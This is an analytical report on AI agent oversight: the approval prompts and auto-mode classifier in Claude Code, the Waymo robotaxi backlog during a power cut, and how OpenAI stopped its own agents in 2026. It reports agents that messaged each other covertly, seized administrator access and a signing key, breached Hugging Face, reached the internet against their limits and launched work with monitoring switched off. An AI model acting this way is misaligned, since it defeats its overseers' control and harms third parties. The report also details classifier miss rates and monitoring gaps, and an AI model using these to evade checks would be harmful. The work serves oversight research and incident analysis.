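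New components can also bypass a user's rules. Claude Code has "ask" rules, which prompt the user for approval before particular actions. It also has add-ons called mods, some of which Claude writes during a session. Since 9 November 2026, a mod's own tool calls have raised no prompt, even for actions covered by the user's ask rules, though deny rules and company policy still apply. A user who wrote an ask rule earlier in the year may reasonably believe it covers everything Claude Code does, but would need to replace it with a deny rule to be sure of stopping a mod from taking that action.

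### Approval by a second model

Anthropic introduced auto mode to reduce prompts, and on 14 August 2026 it began making this mode the default for new sessions on several plans. In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits those inside the project without further checks. Most other actions, including running shell commands and launching subagents, go to a classifier, a separate model that can block them. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action.

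When an action is blocked, the agent keeps running and receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer way to proceed. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a screen and can't ask, it ends the process.

Anthropic has published several measurements of the classifier's errors. The first three rows below come from its engineering article and the other two from its August announcement.

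| Actions tested | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for | 52 | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements to the classifier | Not stated | 7% missed |

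The 17% figure is the most informative about everyday mistakes because the actions came from real sessions, but it is also the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, it could mistake a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) for permission to overwrite the project's history.

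Anthropic chose to accept some of these misses in return for fewer false alarms. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions, but it wrongly blocked about one in 12 ordinary ones (8.5%). Adding the second stage cut false alarms to one in 250 but let through more of the dangerous actions. This may well be the right choice, given how people respond to constant interruptions. However, the miss rate depends partly on how the system is configured, and a later change to reduce user complaints could raise it.

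The classifier did far better than the human testers. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. Both missed about 110 others. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would therefore have caught six more of the 1,053 commands. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but stresses that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

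Evidence from real use points the same way. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode at the time, so those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and because a model graded the harm.

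OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable setting called Auto-review. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, hidden instructions in web pages and other content failed to hijack the newest Claude models in auto mode, but succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this difference cannot be due to auto mode, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models even without approval checks. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The tests also covered deliberate attacks, so they provide little evidence about which system is better at catching an agent's own mistakes.

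Automatic approval can also fail unnoticed. In April 2026 Anthropic fixed a bug that let auto mode ignore limits the user had stated, such as "don't push", when it would otherwise have allowed the action. The effect was similar to losing an instruction in compaction, though the user's words could still be in the conversation. Until November, the main view showed nothing if the classifier returned no answer about a subagent's action.

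Auto mode ignores the broadest saved rules while it is running, because they would let commands skip the classifier. But it leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when the stakes are high. A developer who follows this advice and switches to manual approval before changing a production system reactivates the old Python rule, and will see no prompt for the commands it covers.

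### Less attention or a different kind of supervision

There is a more favourable interpretation of all this automatic approval. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, the company analysed millions of interactions with its products. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by around 750 sessions the share was over 40%. They also interrupted more. According to *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the research, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% after about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next.)

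Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible because a developer who has seen Claude Code run the same tests a hundred times learns little from another approval prompt and can focus instead on whether the work is heading in the right direction. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber likewise argues, in *The human in the loop illusion*, that the data don't simply show that nobody reviews anything.

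The sceptical interpretation is that people stop checking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as modest, and experienced users still interrupt only 9% of turns. The rise could also happen without any increase in vigilance. Users who see prompts can object by refusing one, but users who approve everything automatically can object only by interrupting. More ambitious tasks would also give users more occasions to interrupt. And since Claude Code's original default was to ask about every action, part of the shift may just be people adjusting the program to their taste, as the study text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges.

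These interpretations are partly compatible, because one concerns prompts and the other concerns watching the agent work. The experiment with testers strongly suggests that people stop reading most prompts carefully after the first few dozen, but it did not measure how well they supervise an agent that runs without prompts. The usage figures show that experienced users do interrupt, but not whether they interrupt the right turns. The idea that watching makes up for the lost attention to prompts is therefore still a hypothesis.

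A direct test would repeat the experiment with experienced developers working on familiar code with automatic approval switched on. At a random moment, the screen would show the agent starting something clearly harmful, again without running it. The researchers would record how many developers pressed Esc and how quickly. If Anthropic is right, most would notice. The time matters as much as the proportion because a command can delete a folder in under a second, so even an attentive developer who interrupts two seconds later would lose the files.

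Anthropic could also use existing records to compare how often users interrupt turns with and without a harmful action. Attentive supervisors would interrupt the harmful turns much more often, whereas people who interrupt because they have changed their minds would interrupt both kinds at similar rates. For approval prompts, Anthropic could measure how long users take to answer, since someone who reads the prompts should hesitate over a dangerous command. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would also rule out the possibility that those who kept using Claude Code were more inclined to interrupt from the start.

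Any such study would need to count background agents separately. A developer can watch the main conversation closely without seeing what these agents are doing, and since February 2026 pressing Esc once has not stopped them.

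## Robotaxis that waited for human confirmation in a power cut

At Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, one pool of remote workers answers requests from the whole fleet, whereas a developer using a coding agent answers only that agent's prompts. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. So many cars sent confirmation requests at once that the workers fell behind, and some cars stayed stopped at junctions until somebody answered.

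These cars had stopped by themselves, so the problem was the opposite of Yue's. But overriding an agent, whether to stop it or to get it moving again, takes a person who is free to do it, and Waymo had too few people free that evening.

### How a car requests confirmation

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and then take turns crossing. The software can handle this alone, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which oversees robotaxi services, that the car then waits until a worker responds, usually promptly.

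The request works like an approval prompt and is fail-closed, since a car that gets no answer does not move. Manufacturers generally program autonomous vehicles to stop when they are unsure, according to Fortune (2025). Stopping when a signal was missing made sense for the refund agent because an idle agent pays out no money, but a stopped car still takes up part of the road.

### What happened that evening

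Waymo's cars detected the first dark traffic signals at noon and, by the company's account, had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 PM, Waymo began calling cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM, the cars' requests for human confirmation rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM and had its cars park or return to the depot. It resumed most of the service the next day.

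The suspension stopped new trips but left the existing confirmation requests waiting. Cars returning to the depot presumably still had to cross junctions with no working traffic lights, where they could send more requests.

Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, which delayed responses and added to the congestion. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo, citing trade secrets, refused in early January to tell the CPUC how many cars had stalled.

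Three weeks later it reported that 829 Waymo cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 PM. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the CPUC's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

Some accounts mistake the 1,593 stops for a number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, as does a hearing summary from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. That is nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all 1,593 had been at dark signals, most of the 7,000 crossings would have involved no long wait, but delays at a minority of crossings were enough to cause serious obstruction.

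There may have been a second cause. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed. Neither of Waymo's accounts mentions this, but each explanation could be true of some of the cars. Hiring more remote workers would shorten a queue of requests, but it would not help a car whose request never reached them.

### The arithmetic of a shared queue

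Suppose 20 remote workers each handle one request a minute. On an ordinary day, 15 requests arrive each minute, and the workers keep up. During a power cut, 60 arrive each minute. The workers still handle only 20, so the backlog grows by 40 a minute and reaches 400 after ten minutes. If they answer in order, a car that sends a request at that point waits 20 minutes.

The table compares ways of dealing with the surge. All the numbers are invented, and it assumes that requests arrive evenly.

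| Workers | Requests per minute | Backlog after ten minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | None | None |
| 20 | 60 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 40 | 60 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 60 | 60 | None | None |
| 20 | 30 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 20 | None | None |

Doubling the number of workers shortens the wait, but the backlog keeps growing. To hold it steady, the company would need three times as many workers or a third as many requests.

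The delay also continues after the surge ends. When requests fall back to 15 a minute, the 20 workers can clear only five old requests a minute, so a backlog of 400 takes 80 minutes to clear. An early response that ended the surge after two minutes would have left a backlog of 80, which takes 16 minutes to clear.

The example leaves out that the backlog cannot exceed the number of cars in the area, because a waiting car does not need to send further requests. In the worst case, the backlog reaches that limit and every car is standing still.

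Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for its whole fleet, CBS News reports. KQED puts the fleet at about 3,000 cars, so that would be one worker for about every 43 cars. The ratio is uncertain because KQED gives 70 as the total number of remote workers, and SFCTA lists the ratio among the details Waymo declined to disclose.

One worker for 43 cars may be enough on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told the hearing that the company analyses demand in detail and can add remote workers as it rises. But ordinary demand is a poor guide to demand in a power cut, which can make hundreds of cars send the same request. Workers who answer hundreds of near-identical requests may also start confirming by habit, as users of coding agents do.

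The phone line for emergency services became overloaded too. Mary Ellen Carroll, the emergency management director, said the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and one of them was on hold for 53 minutes, according to testimony quoted by The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo blamed the overload on the same surge in requests. So stuck cars became harder to report when the remote workers were slowest to free them.

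Mayor Daniel Lurie bypassed the phone line by texting Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, an option few people have. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes the exchange. At 5:46 PM he told her that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. She acknowledged his first reports with a thumbs-up. At 8:24 PM, after they had also spoken by phone, she wrote that all the locations were clear, and that her teams had cleared them before 7 PM and were supposed to have told him.

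### A rule from the early fleet

In its blog post, Waymo linked the backlog to its growth. It said it had introduced the confirmation rule "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now refining it "to match our current scale". This strongly implies that Waymo had not properly adapted the rule to its larger fleet, though it may have made smaller adjustments along the way.

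The post also claims that the approach had worked in smaller power cuts, which is believable and helps explain why the rule lasted. Each one would have seemed to confirm that the system worked, although none produced enough requests to overwhelm the workers. Unlike the faults in the refund example, which all began with somebody changing a component, this one could have developed while the rule stayed the same and more cars came to rely on it.

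Waymo's fleet has continued to grow. Its software recalls covered about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 and nearly 3,900 in June 2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Staffing that was adequate in December may have been too low by June.

In its filing, Waymo argued against a required response time for passenger support, partly because staffing and response times may vary as fleets grow. Passenger support is separate from the service that confirms crossings, but the argument could apply to either. A fixed limit may become outdated, but without one, someone has to keep checking that growth hasn't made the waits too long.

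### Why a stationary car is not always safe

A car parked at the kerb is usually safe, but one stopped in a junction can do more harm the longer it stays. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services during the power cut. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

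The number of stopped cars also matters, because a stop that is safe for one robotaxi may be unsafe for a fleet. Other drivers can often get around one stalled car, but several can close a street, and the cars caught behind them may include other robotaxis. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis after an earthquake, flood or fire.

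Waiting for confirmation is reasonable if the answer comes within seconds, but the wait had no effective limit. A safer rule might give the workers a fixed time to respond, after which the car would leave the traffic lane and park. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one. The car would still need a gap in the traffic and somewhere to park, so the time limit would have to be short enough for it to move before the street filled up.

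### Fewer requests, fewer human checks

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars there more information. Jain said that cars at dark signals in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems. It said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but could not tell the supervisors how many people it had added.

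Marking the region is probably the most effective of these changes, because it keeps requests out of the queue. But it removes a human check when the streets are unusually disorderly. During the December power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions. A car that treated such a junction as an ordinary four-way stop could drive against an officer's signal, and a remote worker might have noticed the officer.

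Riggs told the San Francisco Chronicle, in the article that Mass Transit republished, that the jams could have been resolved by letting the cars proceed without this extra check. The 7,000 crossings give his view some support, but Waymo has not said how many of them a worker confirmed, so they don't show how well the cars would have done alone.

A more useful figure would be how often workers told a car to wait. If they did so once in 10,000 requests, the check prevented few mistakes and caused long delays. At a rate of once in 100, workers would stop about 50 crossings in a power cut with 5,000 requests. Waymo could calculate the rate from its records and have people review the cases where workers told the car to wait, to see whether it would have made a mistake.

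The new system also depends on a person or program marking the right area early enough and removing the mark when power returns. If the marked area is too small, cars just outside it will still send requests. If the mark stays too long, a car may cross without confirmation at a signal that is dark for some other reason.

### What officials asked for, and what happened next

At the March hearing, the city's fire and emergency departments recommended connecting their "avoid the area" notices directly to Waymo's software, so that cars would stay away from emergency scenes. Waymo's Sam Cooper took responsibility for the communication failures but would not commit to the connection. KQED reports that AB 1777, a state law already passed by then, requires robotaxi companies to let emergency crews reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds, starting on 1 July 2026. That would help a firefighter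 report a stuck car, but the law doesn't limit how long the car can wait for human confirmation.

In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, an academic and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, calls for federal rules to ensure backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Waymo, by contrast, told the CPUC that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues to address in the commission's current rulemaking.

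On 4 July, three days after the 30-second rule was due to take effect, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock around the city's fireworks. Some robotaxis reportedly ran out of battery, and some took three to four hours to remove because tow trucks could not get through the traffic, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter from Lurie to the state saying that "reports indicated that public safety manual overrides did not work as designed". These reports were not the findings of an investigation, but if they were correct, even emergency workers standing beside a car may have been unable to take control of it. Lurie asked for an override that works, live data for city officials, and tests showing that the cars can handle large events.

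That month the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (*Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, Claims Journal, 2026). Congressman Kevin Mullin then proposed federal standards to prevent such interference. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes his proposal as a response to the incidents in San Francisco.

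On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, a problem unrelated to power cuts. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). CBS News reports that the department noted Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. This time the department will keep the ban in place until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

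## How OpenAI stopped its own agents in July 2026

Unlike Waymo, which knew which cars it had to bring in when it suspended its service, OpenAI had no list of the agents it had to stop in July 2026. Ten days passed between the first alert and the last shutdown. METR (2026), a research nonprofit, found in an investigation with Redwood Research that about 1,200 agents in an internal cybersecurity test had begun exchanging messages without permission, and that some 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

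The fullest account of the shutdown is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. According to the report, staff had looked into the agents' activity twice before the break-in, and the test continued both times.

### Two earlier chances to stop

On 27 June a security tool flagged scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They also found the agents using Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages, as an improvised message board and a route into the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

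The alert had worked and the responders had found the right cause, so this was a failure of judgement. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons, but one plausible explanation is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so signs of an attack could look like a normal part of the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that another team had seen message-board activity and unauthorised internet access a month earlier.

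The second chance came when heavy use by the agents made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, responders investigating the outage found that someone had gained administrator access to the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version with tighter restrictions was running by the early hours of 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight UTC.

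OpenAI had treated the outage as a security breach of one service and blocked the route to administrator access it had found. But the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild also wiped the board, removing the most visible sign of the problem from the working system.

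### From the alert to the last checkpoint

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led OpenAI to its agents.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool raises an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory |
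| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs and disabling the test |
| 20 July | Responders end six pods (groups of programs on a computing cluster) that agents had created, disable 311 repositories used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI blocks ExploitGym from running at all and restricts the network |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role in the break-in |
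| 23 July | By this date, staff have reported every workload using the main model's family shut down, and OpenAI has locked away the model files |
| 25 July | OpenAI halts all training and inference (running a trained model) for the main model and for models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which had received little traffic |

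The "main model", which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, played a smaller part.

The entries for 23 and 25 July are hard to reconcile, because if every workload had stopped by 23 July, little should have been left to halt two days later. The first entry may have covered the jobs staff knew about, and the second may have been a wider order that added the derived models. Either way, the discovery on 29 July means the earlier report of a complete shutdown was wrong.

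### Why one stop took so many steps

OpenAI's responders had no single control that could halt every affected run. In August the company was still developing a tool to find and halt evaluations by workload type, agent type or test. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says that an advanced AI system runs across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull".

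OpenAI needed several measures because each one left part of the problem unsolved. Ending the active runs stopped the agents in them, but someone could have launched ExploitGym again, so OpenAI also had to block the test. Blocking the test did not remove the pods and accounts that agents had already created. It also did not affect other jobs that used the same research model, so OpenAI then shut down the model itself.

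A switch that turned off every copy of GPT-5.6 Sol would have cut off paying customers, whose version had safeguards that the test version lacked. A switch for ExploitGym would have stopped both models in the test without affecting the product. Being able to halt one test, one model or one kind of agent makes it easier to stop quickly, because a mistaken shutdown would do less damage.

On 13 July, agents obtained Artifactory's signing key, the secret it uses to certify that a login token is genuine. They left key material in storage that other agents could read. On 19 July, agents running on a different model in a separate test found this material and used it to issue themselves a new administrator token.

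Anyone who holds a signing key can make new tokens, so deleting accounts and cancelling old tokens doesn't shut them out. The operator has to replace the key or remove the service that trusts it. The agents obtained this key eight days after the revocation of 5 July, so that revocation could not have helped. A second revocation limited to existing accounts and tokens would also have failed. OpenAI blocked access to Artifactory on 20 July, later removed it from the agents' environment, and began rebuilding the systems the agents had compromised.

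Some of the effects were also outside OpenAI's control. The agents had stored files in an account at another company, and OpenAI wanted to preserve the files as evidence before removing them. Only Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials. It had already replaced two of them when OpenAI contacted it on 20 July, which helped the companies realise they were investigating the same incident.

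### Knowing what there is to stop

The checkpoint found on 29 July is the clearest evidence that OpenAI's inventory was incomplete. Staff probably missed it partly because it had little traffic. A model that answers a few requests a day is easy to miss if staff look for running models by checking which ones are busy. The checkpoint could still have been capable of the same behaviour as the rest of its family.

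Responders needed more than a list of agents. They needed to know which runs belonged to ExploitGym so they could stop it, and they needed a record of which models OpenAI had built from the research model so they could halt those too. The pods, repositories and administrator accounts that agents had created would not have appeared on any list of approved systems, so responders had to search for them during the emergency. OpenAI counted 22 administrator accounts created by agents, but the search may have missed others.

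OpenAI's planned halt tool will have the same weakness if it relies on labels. If an engineer copied an ExploitGym run to investigate a bug and labeled the copy "debugging", an order to halt all ExploitGym runs would miss it. The tool could still report success, as the refund agent's console did.

Agents that start other work make the list harder to maintain. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed several cases in which an agent had launched a new deployment with monitoring switched off, so the agent was still monitored but the work it had started was not. OpenAI now plans to require a documented case for how it will monitor each category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that falls short. This is better than asking people to keep a list up to date, because the workload's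 team will soon notice and correct a missing entry if it causes a shutdown. Otherwise, nobody learns that the entry is missing until an emergency.

### Noticing late and stopping late

The first confirmed leak of data from Hugging Face's servers occurred early on 11 July, more than eight days before the alert of 19 July. Responders began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Nearly all the harm to Hugging Face occurred before the alert, when even a perfect stop button would have made no difference because nobody at OpenAI knew there was a reason to press it.

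Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. The company had monitors that read the chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before acting) of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It had also deliberately left out other safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. As a result, the tests most likely to produce dangerous behaviour had less supervision than routine internal coding work.

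In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created another administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Responders were therefore depending on a tool whose credentials the agents held, though OpenAI doesn't report that the agents interfered with it.

The responders spent part of this time working out what to stop. The alert concerned accounts linked to Artifactory, and OpenAI only later connected it to ExploitGym. Until they made that connection, the responders could either stop everything that used Artifactory, interrupting a great deal of legitimate research, or keep investigating while the agents continued.

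On both 27 June and 5 July, OpenAI noticed something and could have halted the test, so neither event fits either kind of delay. Faster detection would not have helped on 27 June, because the people who received the alert decided against stopping. They lacked a rule requiring them to stop when in doubt.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI introduced such a rule after the incident. Its monitors now check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of dangerous behaviour and alert OpenAI's staff, whereas the monitor that pauses a single session asks that session's user what to do. The table separates what OpenAI described as working in late August from what it was still building.

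| Measure | Status in August 2026 | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity | In use, with the time as a goal | A monitor that covers the run |
| Page responders at any hour for the most severe alerts | In use | The alert getting the top severity rating |
| Pause the activity unless responders can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In use, as an instruction to staff | Responders knowing what to pause and having the means to do it |
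| End an evaluation if nobody answers the page | Planned | An automatic stop that works |
| Halt runs across the company by workload, agent or test | Planned | Correct labels on every run |
| Shut down severe cases with no human involvement | Long-term goal | A monitor reliable enough to act alone |

The most important change is to the default when people are unsure. In June the run continued because nobody had established that it should stop. Under the new rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless somebody establishes that the alert is false. This applies the fail-closed principle to a human decision. The rule would have changed the outcome on 27 June if the alert had received the top rating, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real and could not have dismissed the alert as a false positive.

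If the notification takes the full 30 minutes and the responders use all of their own 30, the agents can run for an hour before anyone has to pause them. Responding within an hour is achievable without special automation. On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute discovered that an OpenAI model it was testing had used real accounts and services outside the test. OpenAI reports that the institute stopped the evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. The institute probably had far fewer runs to trace than OpenAI did, so the comparison is rough.

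OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI knew what had happened when it made this assessment, and had used that knowledge to improve the monitors for its review of past runs. The next incident may look different. A page also only alerts people, which the 27 June alert had already done.

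The monitoring is expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that one new system, which checks the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, requires roughly 20% more computing. False alarms add to the expense when they pause a large training run. OpenAI will therefore have a constant incentive to give fewer alerts the top rating. The 30-minute rule applies only to top-rated alerts, so an operator could steadily reduce the number of cases it covers without changing the rule itself.

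OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The restart rules may be as important as the stop rules, because the tests resumed on 7 July before the leaders in charge understood how the agents had been communicating. After the July shutdown, OpenAI approved restarts one workload at a time and did not automatically clear even the lower-risk cybersecurity tests.

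### The first test of the new process

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Because these pauses were planned, staff had time to prepare. The first known emergency under the new process came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot although it was supposed to have no internet access.

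The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but didn't, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand (TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026)). OpenAI noticed the problem in a few minutes, compared with more than eight days in July. The time needed to stop it fell much less, from about five and a half hours to two and a half, even though staff had only one run to stop and knew which one it was.

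Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports OpenAI's explanation that the missing automatic stop caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. This is understandable, because if staff expect the system to end dangerous runs, a run that is still going could mean either that the stop has failed or that the system has classified the run as safe. If the system had attempted a shutdown, a clear message that the attempt had failed would have settled the question.

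The 30-minute rule should have covered this situation, because under it people are supposed to pause the activity whatever the software does. If the alert was in the most severe class, the run lasted about two hours longer than the rule allows. The automatic stop may have made things worse by giving staff a reason to wait. As recently as 2 September, OpenAI had told two members of Congress that it was still building automated shutdown, so staff were presumably relying on a system that was at most a few weeks old.

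OpenAI then made a much broader stop, and by 25 September it had paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed a fix and tested the system further. A stop this broad works without identifying which runs share the fault, so it can make up for a poor inventory, but it also halts a lot of unaffected work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since it announced its new safeguards in August, and concludes that the safeguards were insufficient. That conclusion is fair for the network controls and the automatic stop, but the monitoring did what OpenAI had promised.

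The October disclosures also showed that a quick response to the most severe alerts depends on rating alerts correctly. In two of the cases, agents doing ordinary engineering work had weakened the monitoring, but neither case received the top severity rating. Only alerts with that rating page the security team immediately, and no automatic stop ended either run. Operators who want to protect their ability to stop agents therefore have good reason to give any loss of monitoring the top rating.

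In its August report, OpenAI gives a general security warning that also applies to the stop path. OpenAI says gaps often arise through "the combination of several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks", or because someone changes a system without realising that it matters for security. The refund agent's stop path failed in the same way. OpenAI's answer is to have its own AI agents attack its systems continually, to check that the protections still hold. Those attacks would need to include the automatic stop, for example by triggering a severe alert in a harmless run and timing how long the run takes to end. A test like this before 20 September might have caught the fault.

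### What outsiders can check

Nearly everything known about how OpenAI stopped its agents comes from OpenAI. Forlini reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July. This period covers the break-in and the restart that preceded it, but not the decision of 27 June, the response to the outage or anything OpenAI did from 19 July onwards. METR praised the company for supplying about 1,300 agent transcripts. The transcripts make the account of the agents' behaviour much more credible, but they do not help verify the shutdown. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers.

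There is still reason to believe the account, because it includes several facts that embarrass the company, such as the advice to let the run continue in June. However, OpenAI's two publications of 26 August differ in how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the public summary says some of them "should have".

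OpenAI's record of disclosure is mixed. Three days after it revealed its role in the break-in, a spokesperson promised a full technical report without giving a date (Fortune (2026)), and the company published it about a month later. But according to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed an earlier incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters reported it. The July timeline may therefore leave out some failed attempts to stop the agents.

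OpenAI's letter of 2 September to Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui did not include the logs of the July incident. Casar called this deeply concerning and accused the company of not taking the incidents seriously enough (The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026)). OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold the raw logs, which could contain other companies' credentials or details of unfixed flaws.

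A record of when each run, account and checkpoint stopped would reveal far less, and it would answer the main open questions about the shutdown. OpenAI gives the minute responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs, but not when the last one ended. It also does not say what the checkpoint it found on 29 July had been doing in the ten days since the alert.

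## Emergency switches and emergency access in the cloud outages of 2025

In August 2026, OpenAI was still building a tool to halt runs across the company, but some cloud companies already had controls that could switch off a feature on all their machines within minutes. Three outages in 2025, none caused by an AI agent, tested such controls and the logins that protect them. Two were at Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic between websites and their visitors, and one was at Google Cloud, which rents out computers and software.

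The outages matter here because operators stop deployed agents through the same kinds of systems. The refund agent's stop flag, for instance, is a setting that a configuration system has to deliver to every worker. Operators can also use a feature flag, a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a new release. Either way, someone has to log in to change the setting.

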